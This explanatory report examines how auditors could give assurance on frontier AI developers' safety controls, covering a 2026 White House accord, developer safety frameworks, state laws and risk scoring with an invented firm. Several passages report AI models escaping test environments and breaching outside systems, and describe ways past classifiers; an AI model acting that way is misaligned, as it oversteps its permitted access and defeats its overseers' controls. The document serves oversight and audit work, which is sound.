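# Assurance of AI developers' safety controls and the risk that remains

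## What it means to give reasonable assurance about a safety control

Companies that build the most capable AI models use safety controls such as filters that block dangerous requests, systems that monitor for abuse, and rules about when a new model may go on sale. They also tell customers and governments that these controls work. Assurance is a conclusion that such a claim is true, based on evidence and usually reached by someone other than the person responsible. Accountants have long given assurance about companies' books, and American auditors also give it about the controls used to produce them. Assurance about AI safety controls is much newer, and most of its vocabulary comes from accounting.

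### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies, on the same day, to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the text appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Each company undertook to set up four layers of controls and audits:

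1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (roughly, whether a model does what its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
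3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The words about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

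The accord is not legally binding. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it has no penalties, supervising agency, certification process, or rule about who counts as an independent auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that he described the approach as "self-policing". However, the signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

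The accord set no dates either. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House published a short list of dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. SpaceX, which owns xAI, takes xAI's place on the December list. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish any work.

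The deadlines are in a slightly odd order, with the auditors arriving a month before the companies need to have written down the minimum standards for the controls under audit. The wording also changed between September and December. Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether controls are operating as intended. Under the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring is a different job from assessing controls, because someone who monitors a model is another control, and somebody else has to check whether the monitoring works. In financial auditing, rules keep the two jobs separate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States, and its standard for auditing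 internal controls, *AS 2201*, specifies that the auditor's own procedures are not part of the company's controls. The White House may have meant nothing by the change in wording, but a company that took the December version literally could hire a monitoring contractor, meet the deadline, and still have nobody independent checking its controls.

### Controls, and the risk they act on

A safety control is a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a harmful event. For financial controls, the PCAOB distinguishes between preventive controls, which aim to stop an error or fraud from occurring, and detective controls, which aim to find one that has already occurred. Computer security also uses corrective controls, which limit or undo the damage.

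An invented company makes the differences easier to see. Call it Larkfield. It does not exist, and every figure attached to it here is made up. Larkfield sells access to a general-purpose AI model, and it relies on three controls:

- A classifier, which is a second and smaller model, reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones, such as a request for help in making a nerve agent.
- A monitoring system looks at how each account behaves over days and weeks and flags suspicious accounts to a team of human reviewers, who can suspend them.
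- An isolated environment, a group of machines with no route to the open internet, holds Larkfield's agents while staff test them. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

The classifier and the isolated environment are preventive controls. The monitoring is detective, and the suspension that may follow is corrective. An alarm that sounds when an agent tries to reach the internet from the isolated environment would be an additional detective control.

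Real developers have longer lists of controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces how an outsider might use a model to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, and identifies the points where a control could stop the attack. The company can discover the dangerous capability before release, restrict the model's output with classifiers, detect misuse in live traffic and contain a confirmed incident. It can also decline to release the model, a control that relies on people meeting to make a decision and involves hardly any software. These controls depend on one another. In the paper's sample audit finding, a company's ordinary data-retention rules delete the records of an incident before anyone investigates it. The company knows that something happened but cannot work out why, so its corrective control has very little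 information to draw on.

Inherent risk is the risk of harm before any control acts. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the controls in place. Suppose Larkfield receives 1,000 seriously dangerous requests a month. The classifier blocks 950. Of the 50 that get through, reviewers alerted by monitoring suspend the account in 30 cases before the user can use the answer. That leaves 20 requests, or 2% of the total.

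That sum probably understates Larkfield's residual risk. It treats the 50 requests that beat the classifier as if they came from ordinary users, when many will have come from the most skilled and patient ones, who are also the most likely to look innocent to a monitoring system. If the reviewers catch 10 of them instead of 30, the residual figure doubles to 40. The sum also counts all requests equally, though one of the 20 might be far worse than the other 19 together. It covers only one route to harm, and Gomez and colleagues point out that controls on a model's behaviour offer no protection against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could run Larkfield's model without the classifier or monitoring.

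Inherent risk also changes, and in AI it changes quickly. Financial auditors decide which accounts matter based on inherent risk, "without regard to the effect of controls", and for a stable business their answer may hold from one year to the next. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days. They also note that in August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people using its model were still closely directing the operation, and three months later it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI had done most of the work. Larkfield's classifier could keep blocking 95% of dangerous requests through a change like that, and the residual risk would still rise, because each request that got through would give the attacker more help.

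### The parties to an engagement

In an assurance engagement, one party makes a claim, a second examines it, and a third relies on the result. In company accounts these are management, the auditor and investors. *AS 1000* (2024), the PCAOB's general standard on auditors' responsibilities, makes management responsible for the accounts, for maintaining effective controls and for assessing whether they are effective. The auditor is responsible for giving an opinion, must be independent of the company "both in fact and in appearance", and must put the duty to protect investors above any relationship with management.

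In the AI case, Larkfield makes the claim, for instance that its classifier blocked at least 95% of dangerous requests between October and December. An examiner tests that claim against criteria, the standards for judging a control, which might come from a law or from Larkfield's own safety framework.

The third party is harder to identify. The accord's signatories wrote that the four layers would give confidence to each company, its customers and the public. But the board committee is the only reader the accord guarantees the auditor, and the National Law Review observes that the companies need not publish the audit reports. The public may therefore learn of an auditor's opinion only through the company's description of it, whereas an investor in a listed company can read the opinion itself, even when it is adverse.

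The internal team in the accord's second layer also gives a kind of assurance. Internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board, know the systems well and can follow a repair over months. Outsiders may still see this as what Gomez and colleagues call "marking one's own homework", and the third layer addresses that concern.

Assurance about controls also differs from testing a model. Gomez and colleagues found in late 2025 that outside checks on frontier developers were mostly standard security certificates and evaluations of particular capabilities and safeguards by organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. They saw little evidence of assurance over company-wide controls. An evaluation may show that Larkfield's model can help design a pathogen, which bears on inherent risk, but it doesn't show whether the classifier was running on a given day.

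### Reasonable, limited and absolute assurance

The PCAOB defines reasonable assurance as "not absolute assurance, but a high level of assurance". Auditors reach it by reducing audit risk, the chance of giving a favourable opinion when the claim is materially false, to "an appropriately low level". The PCAOB doesn't attach a percentage to either phrase. Its standard on audit risk, *AS 1101*, does require auditors to collect more evidence when the accounts are more likely to contain a serious error, because they must then tolerate a smaller chance of missing one. The effort varies, but the level of confidence is supposed to stay the same. An examiner who suspected that Larkfield had rushed its classifier would have to test it harder than one with no such suspicion to give the same opinion.

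Limited assurance takes less work than reasonable assurance and provides less confidence. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information, a practitioner giving limited assurance may accept a greater risk of being wrong and must word the conclusion differently. A reasonable-assurance report on Larkfield would give a positive opinion that the classifier operated effectively, in all material respects, from October to December. A limited-assurance report would state that nothing had come to the practitioner's attention to suggest otherwise. The second conclusion is only as strong as the search behind it, and someone who looked at very little can write it honestly, but a casual reader will take the two as equivalent.

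Gomez and colleagues settle on the lower level of assurance partly because access to evidence is limited. They describe METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might work against its own developer. METR relied mainly on the company's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and directly inspected little of the underlying sensitive evidence. Such a review can be useful, but it would be a weak basis for a reasonable-assurance opinion in the accountant's sense.

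Both levels of assurance describe how confident the examiner is in a claim, and the claim itself may be modest. Larkfield's examiner could give reasonable assurance, on excellent evidence, that the classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests, but the other 5% would still get through. Residual risk can be high even when assurance is high, so a headline that an auditor has "assured" a company's safety controls leaves out how much risk remains, which most people would want to know.

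The accord's claim has this kind of gap. Its second and third layers concern whether controls are "operating as intended". The PCAOB distinguishes a control that fails to run as designed from one that runs as designed but misses its objective, and counts both as deficient. If Larkfield's engineers built the classifier to read only English, and it reads every English request, it is operating as intended, even though a user can bypass it by writing in Finnish. An auditor who read "intended" broadly would report this, but the text does not require auditors to.

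Thresholds borrowed from accounting need similar care. An auditor of financial controls looks for a material weakness, a deficiency that leaves a "reasonable possibility" that the controls will neither prevent nor detect a material error in the accounts. The PCAOB takes the meaning of that phrase from an older accounting rule on contingencies, which excludes remote chances. This is sensible for accounts, since no company could guard against every remote chance of error. But for Larkfield, a remote chance of helping someone start a pandemic may be the main reason to have a classifier. An examiner who applied the accounting threshold unchanged could correctly find no material weakness under the standard without having examined that risk.

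### Why no examiner can offer certainty

Accountants long ago gave up on absolute assurance, which would mean no chance of a wrong opinion. PCAOB's *AS 1001*, since replaced by AS 1000, gave the reason as "the nature of audit evidence and the characteristics of fraud", meaning that auditors see only part of the record and people who commit fraud try to hide it.

The examiner sees only part of the evidence because they work from a sample. Nobody can recheck every transaction, so in the model report in AS 2201 the auditor states that the audit included examining evidence "on a test basis". Suppose that Larkfield's reviewers close 10,000 flagged accounts as harmless in a year. The examiner picks 300 of these at random and agrees with the reviewers every time. If the reviewers had wrongly cleared one account in every hundred, the examiner would have had about a 5% chance of drawing a clean sample,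 and 100 dangerous users would still have their accounts. A larger sample would shrink that chance, but only checking all 10,000 would remove it, and even then the examiner might misread a case just as the reviewer did.

The PCAOB names three further limits: lapses in human judgement, collusion and management override. A tired reviewer at Larkfield might mistake a weapons project for a chemistry course. If two employees must approve any exemption from the classifier, two who collude can exempt whomever they like, and the paperwork will still look correct. A chief executive who fears a rival's launch can order a release before the tests in the isolated environment are complete. Override is especially awkward for an examiner because much of the evidence comes through management, and the standard requires the auditor to obtain written representations from the same people.

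Assurance is also limited in time. An auditor's opinion on internal control applies as of a stated date, and the model report includes a warning that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions". That routine warning deserves more weight than usual when a business replaces its main product every few months. Larkfield's examiner might test the classifier against one model in December and sign the opinion in February, when customers are already using another model.

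The PCAOB calls these limits "known features of the financial reporting process" and reasons that a company can therefore build in safeguards that reduce the risk without eliminating it. Some of those safeguards carry over directly to Larkfield. It can rotate the staff who approve exemptions, which makes collusion harder, and a board committee can hear from the examiner without the chief executive present, which makes override harder to conceal. But the PCAOB's argument depends on knowing the limits in advance, and its list consists of things that people do. Larkfield's isolated environment has to contain an agent that may find its own way out while trying to finish a task, and accountants have no record of such failures to design a safeguard from.

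## The standards against which controls are judged

An examiner who finds that Larkfield's classifier blocks 95% of dangerous requests still needs criteria before giving an opinion, because 95% might be excellent for a spam filter and far too low for one that blocks requests about nerve agents. Two honest examiners with the same evidence could reach opposite opinions if they used different criteria.

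American rules largely settle which standards apply to companies' financial controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, requires management to judge these controls against a framework from an outside body that consulted the public before adopting it. Most companies use the framework from COSO, a committee of five professional associations, and the auditor must use the same framework as management. AI safety controls have no equivalent of COSO, so an examiner must first assess whether the available criteria are suitable.

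### Suitable criteria

Under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, a practitioner must decide before accepting an engagement whether the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

- Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers to make their decisions.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions.
- Reliable criteria lead different practitioners to reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
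- Neutral criteria are free from bias.
- Understandable criteria produce information that the intended readers can follow.

Suppose Larkfield's managers draft two objectives for the classifier. One is that it "provides robust protection against misuse". The other is that every request from October to December passes through the classifier before the model answers, and that each month the classifier blocks at least 95% of 2,000 test requests written by outside chemists and biologists in the ten languages Larkfield's customers use most.

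The vague objective is unreliable, since one examiner may consider 90% robust while another insists on 99.9%. It is also easy to misunderstand, because a customer may take "robust" to mean that nobody gets through. The precise objective is much more reliable and much easier to understand. Anyone who reruns the test should get nearly the same figure, and Larkfield can explain that figure to a customer in a sentence.

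The precise objective may still be unsuitable. If each test request is a single message, the criterion is incomplete, because a patient attacker can split a dangerous question into several harmless-looking ones. If Larkfield ran the test in September, scored 96% and then set the pass mark at 95%, the criterion isn't neutral. Its relevance is also questionable, because the public cares about harm and the block rate is only a proxy for it. An examiner won't find any of these faults by measuring the classifier more carefully.

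ISAE 3000 presumes that criteria are suitable when they come from law, or from a recognised expert body with a transparent process, unless there are signs to the contrary. A company's own criteria get no such presumption. In AI, most of the detailed criteria are in documents that the companies wrote.

### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

The evaluator METR proposed in 2023 that developers publish policies for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that had done so. The policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include both procedures that an auditor could test and safety standards that mostly call for judgement.

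Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. An auditor could check much of it using dates and email records. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks from its models, every three to six months. Each report must describe the situation as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy, and the public version must disclose that each redaction exists.

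The policy's main safety standard is much harder to audit. It applies to models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make chemical or biological weapons. For these, a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. An auditor would have to decide what counts as "strong" and "significantly". Even an auditor who found the argument too weak might have no breach to report, because the standard is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic expects to meet it but does not guarantee that it will. The previous version of the policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones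 would set the pace of development.

In one firmer technical commitment, Anthropic says it will keep its classifiers at least as robust as its original Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it built to block help with such weapons. An auditor could run the old and new filters against the same attacks and compare the results. This would show whether protection had weakened, but not whether the original filters were good enough.

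Anthropic will also commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A separate external review of the Risk Reports assesses the quality of the company's reasoning and the level of risk. But it is mandatory only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that oversees the company requests it.

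OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder describes two kinds of document that inform release decisions under the framework, one on a model's capabilities and one on the safeguards. An auditor could check that both existed before a launch and that the right people had read them. Deciding whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm takes judgement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the requirements behind that phrase as stronger than before. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* disputes how much this commits the company to, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. That objection seems right for auditing, since the procedure would look the same whether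 a safeguards report rested on thorough or thin evidence.

OpenAI's framework was also about to change. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the document, much of which dated back to 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported this shortly after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first time OpenAI had placed any model at that level. OpenAI made this finding, its most serious yet, under the version of the framework it was already replacing. An auditor reporting on all of 2026 would have to specify which version applied on which day.

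Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) sets out the clearest sequence of steps. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. If the model reaches a "critical capability level", staff write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The release goes ahead only if an internal governance body finds the residual risk acceptable. An auditor could confirm the order of events and read the safety case. However, some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, can skip the assessment. A later version of a model needs a new assessment only if the company believes that the gain in capability could materially undermine its earlier reasoning.

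Google DeepMind doesn't define "acceptable" numerically and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. It also considers what other companies already offer. If a comparable public model has weaker safeguards, Google's own release adds less risk and is easier to accept. This is a sensible way to assess the harm one more release would do, but it is a poor audit criterion. The same classifier could fail in March and pass in June because a competitor had released a model with weaker safeguards, and two companies could each justify weak controls by pointing to the other. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside critique, describes the update as an overall improvement that still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

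### Why compliance does not show safety

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes between compliance assurance, which is about whether a developer follows its published framework, and adequacy assurance, which is about whether the framework meets minimum safety standards. If Larkfield's policy requires a quarterly review of the classifier, four reviews a year will satisfy a compliance auditor, even if every review finds that the classifier is weak and nobody fixes it.

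A company that writes its own criteria can also change them. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy updates page where it fell short of its policy in the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and responded by extending the interval to six months. Its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold safety margin between the tested models and a dangerous level of capability, and the next version of the policy replaced that margin with a more general requirement.

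Anthropic explained both changes by saying that rushing made evaluations worse and that nobody knew how to predict a sixfold margin with confidence. These reasons are plausible, and the company deserves credit for publishing the failures. But a listed company that missed an accounting deadline could not then double the time allowed, and an investor would have little confidence in an audit if it could.

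The missed deadline also shows that a developer may breach its standard without adding much danger. The three extra days probably made nobody less safe, and Anthropic says they improved the tests. By contrast, its May 2025 revision removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard must protect against. The company argued that, for the weapons risks in question, theft by an insider mattered much less than tricks that let large numbers of users past the safeguards. Whether or not that was right, a security programme weak only against sophisticated insiders would have failed the standard on 13 May and met it on 14 May without changing. A compliance audit would have recorded the missed deadline as an exception but had nothing to report about the change on insiders.

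### What the law adds

California came close to a more demanding approach in 2024. Early drafts of Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer would have given this assurance about its own model, whereas in accounting the phrase means an opinion from an independent examiner. Critics in the industry argued that nobody could honestly promise so much. In August the bill's sponsor replaced the phrase with a duty to take "reasonable care", but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

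The change of wording mattered because reasonable assurance describes how confident someone is entitled to be in a result, while reasonable care, a term from negligence law, describes roughly the precautions a sensible developer would take in the circumstances. If nobody in the industry knows how to make a classifier withstand a determined attacker, Larkfield could take every reasonable precaution and still have no grounds for confidence. Reasonable care is also awkward for an auditor, because courts usually decide what it required after the harm has happened. The final version of the bill did provide for annual independent audits, but of compliance with the bill's own requirements.

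Its successor, Senate Bill 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies and reviews mitigations, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and uses internal governance to make sure staff carry all this out. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The law does not set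 the thresholds or require the company to hire an outside assessor, and legislators removed a provision for independent audits starting in 2030 before they passed the bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and the evidence informs later policy. This is a reasonable way to regulate something that few people understand yet, but it postpones deciding what counts as adequate.

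SB 53 makes a self-written policy more useful to an auditor because it is now illegal for a company to break its published framework. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. If Larkfield publishes a target of 95% for its filters, it is in violation at 94%, whereas a promise of "robust" filters would be very hard to enforce. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices California still has to make, and it may be the most important one for an auditor.

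The auditor also has to decide which document to use. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European code, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. An opinion that a company "follows its safety framework" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the framework.

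New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. From 1 January 2027, the law will require large developers to publish and follow frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Illinois has also enacted a framework law, which Singer and colleagues trace to SB 53. ARI argues that these state laws were necessary steps but don't guarantee that any framework is adequate.

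The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks for more. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework, including measurable tiers of risk and the criteria for accepting it. They must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. The deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

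| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The code also has signatories assign someone internally, such as a chief audit executive, to provide assurance to the board's supervisory side or another independent body about whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. This job is broader than checking whether controls are "operating as intended", the accord's phrase. An internal auditor at Larkfield who thought the 95% target too low would have a clear reason to tell the board. But the developer still chooses how much risk to accept, so the code doesn't supply an outside measure of adequacy either.

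### Published technical standards

Standards bodies have written much more about AI in general than about catastrophic risk. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each. Neither document sets a level of performance that controls must reach. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard against which companies can be certified, covers how an organisation manages AI. Larkfield could follow all three and still not know whether 95% is enough.

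The closest thing to a technical standard for a catastrophic risk covers the theft of model weights. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published five security levels, graded by the attackers a developer could withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND also listed concrete measures for each level, which it called benchmarks. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with" the fourth level for models that could automate AI research. Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels, but adopts only the goals and principles, not the benchmarks.

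This choice removes most of what an auditor could test. An auditor can find out fairly easily whether a company checks the backgrounds of staff with access to the weights, but it is far harder to find out whether the company could hold off a well-funded criminal group. Google DeepMind can fairly reply that RAND described the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The company also names its own measures for the level it calls 2+, including dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response, but it says that these "may" be part of the level, so an auditor could not fail it for lacking one.

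### Outcomes or prescribed measures

Criteria for safety controls can be prescriptive, specifying what a developer must do, or outcome-based, specifying what it must achieve and leaving the method open. Anthropic has moved from prescriptive criteria towards outcome-based ones. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy set required mitigations for each level of capability and committed it to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic made the requirements less prescriptive in 2024, and in 2026 it stopped specifying lists of controls for future models after finding them "overly rigid".

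There is a good case for not fixing detailed tests and rules in advance. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed frequently and that tests fixed in advance could miss emerging risks. Attackers also adapt. If a regulator had required Larkfield to block a list of chemical names, users would soon have learned to describe the molecules instead, and the rule would have become useless even though the company still complied with it.

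Nobody can observe the outcome that matters most. A year without an AI-assisted pandemic is very little evidence that Larkfield's classifier works, since such a year was likely anyway. The examiner therefore judges an argument about risk, and competent people disagree about whether such arguments are sound. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a standard prescribes specific measures instead, two auditors will usually get the same answer, the public can compare companies, and a breach is discovered before anyone is hurt.

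Some outcomes can be measured, at least by comparison. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a goal, set in February with a target date of 1 January 2027, of building an internal method for finding ways past its classifiers. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself, but an outside examiner could repeat the comparison. The examiner would need a rule for weighing one severe discovery against twenty minor ones, because the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

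ARI proposes that the federal government set minimum standards and revise them regularly, without ever reducing the margin of safety. Private verifiers might eventually check compliance, but the government would still judge whether controls are adequate. This would stop companies from editing their own criteria. The proposal's weakness is that the government may know too little to set good standards. ARI itself says that developers have the deepest expertise, and a poor standard set by a regulator would have the force of law.

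For a control like Larkfield's classifier, the two kinds of criteria work best together. To make evidence available, an outside body could require that every request pass through the filter, that the company keep the logs for a fixed period, and that two people sign any exemption. The same body could set a target block rate and commission the test requests, but let Larkfield's engineers decide how to reach the target. If the classifier then missed it, the examiner would have the records to find out why.

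## Ranking known risks to decide which controls to examine

A sample audit plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days to check a developer's safety classifier and 80 to check the developer's ability to respond to incidents. An examiner with 300 days a year at Larkfield could do about three checks of that size. Larkfield has dozens of controls, from the classifier to the lock on the server room, so most will go unexamined in any one year, and the examiner needs a defensible way to choose which to examine.

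### From a list of risks to an audit plan

Financial auditors work from the top down to choose which controls to test. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, they begin with the financial statements as a whole and with controls that affect the entire company, such as the board's oversight of management. They then identify the accounts where a material error is reasonably possible and ask what could go wrong in each, often following one transaction from start to finish to find the points where an error could enter. They select controls to test only after these steps. They can skip a control whose failure could not plausibly lead to a material error, and they can skip a redundant control unless the company wants the redundancy. Larkfield usually does want it. For example, its monitoring exists because the classifier misses things, so a good test result for the classifier doesn't justify skipping the monitoring.

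Gomez and colleagues describe a similar process for internal auditors, in five stages. At Larkfield it might go like this:

1. The auditors read the company's strategy, board papers and safety framework, and learn that a stronger model will go on sale in March.
2. They list the risks in a register, score each for likelihood and impact, and record whether it is rising.
3. They trace how each risk, such as a customer's use of the model in a cyberattack, could turn into harm, and note the controls along the route.
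4. They draw up a plan that gives each examination a date, a number of days and a list of the evidence it needs, and the board approves it.
5. They test the controls and report what they find, which feeds into the next round of scores.

Gomez and colleagues would concentrate effort where residual risk is highest. But residual risk depends on how well the controls work, which nobody knows until someone tests them. If Larkfield's managers are sure that the classifier is excellent, they will give misuse a low residual score, and the auditors will examine the controls on other risks instead. The PCAOB avoids this problem by having auditors select accounts based on inherent risk. Inherent risk seems the safer starting point for AI as well, at least until someone independent has tested each important control once.

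The examiner next decides how much to test each control. The PCAOB requires more evidence when a control is more likely to be ineffective or when its failure would do more damage. Recent changes, past errors and complexity are all reasons to test more. An automated control generally needs less testing if the company's general IT controls are sound, because software that rejects an unbalanced entry today will reject it tomorrow. The examiner shouldn't test Larkfield's classifier less just because it is automated, since a user who rewords a request may get a different answer.

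How often auditors should test a control depends on how quickly the findings go out of date. Gomez and colleagues expect this to happen fastest for models and classifiers, because attackers keep finding new ways past them, and slowest for governance. Larkfield's auditors might therefore test the classifier every quarter and the board committee once a year. They should also revise the plan itself during the year, which takes little more than the chief auditor's time. The PCAOB also wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

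### Scoring five failures at Larkfield

A failure mode is a specific way a system or control can fail. Suppose the examiner has listed five at Larkfield and wants to rank them. The simplest tool is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The examiner scores each failure mode from 1 to 5 on both, and in many versions ranks them by the product of the two scores.

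Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering, scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually on scales from 1 to 10. The detection score is high when people are unlikely to notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number.

| Failure mode | Matrix: likelihood × severity | FMEA: severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|
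| Classifier passes a nerve-agent question split over many messages | 3 × 5 = 15 | 9 × 5 × 8 = 360 |
| Reviewer clears a dangerous account as harmless | 3 × 4 = 12 | 7 × 5 × 7 = 245 |
| Agent under test reaches the internet | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 × 3 × 2 = 48 |
| Thief copies the model's weights | 1 × 5 = 5 | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 |
| Classifier blocks a student's harmless homework | 5 × 1 = 5 | 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 |

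Both methods rank the split question first and the careless reviewer second, which seems right. But they also rank the stolen model and blocked homework equally. Multiplying the ratings gives 100 for both (10 × 2 × 5 and 2 × 10 × 5), and the matrix gives both a 5. This is strange, because a thief could keep misusing the model for years, while blocked homework delays a student by a few minutes. An examiner who followed these scores would treat a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equally urgent.

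FMEA also ranks the escaped agent last, below the homework, even though several of the accord's signatories have already disclosed such escapes. The agent scores only 2 for detection because Larkfield's isolated environment has an alarm, but nobody has tested it. The low score is therefore justified only if the alarm works, which the examiner is there to check.

### The trouble with multiplying scores

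These scores are ordinal, which means that they only put things in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has shown that it is five times worse. Larkfield could replace each severity score with its square, so that the scale ran 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100. Every failure would keep its place in order of severity, so the new scale would hold the same information. But the ranking of the risks depends on which of these equivalent scales Larkfield uses. With squared severities, the theft would score 1,000, the escaped agent 384 and the homework 200, so the escaped agent would overtake the homework.

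Multiplication makes sense with real quantities. If the theft would cost the world $10 billion and happens once in 100 years, it costs $100 million a year on average. If Larkfield wrongly blocks 100,000 requests a year and each one wastes $10 of somebody's time, the cost is $1 million a year. The theft is a hundred times worse, though the two got the same number in the FMEA.

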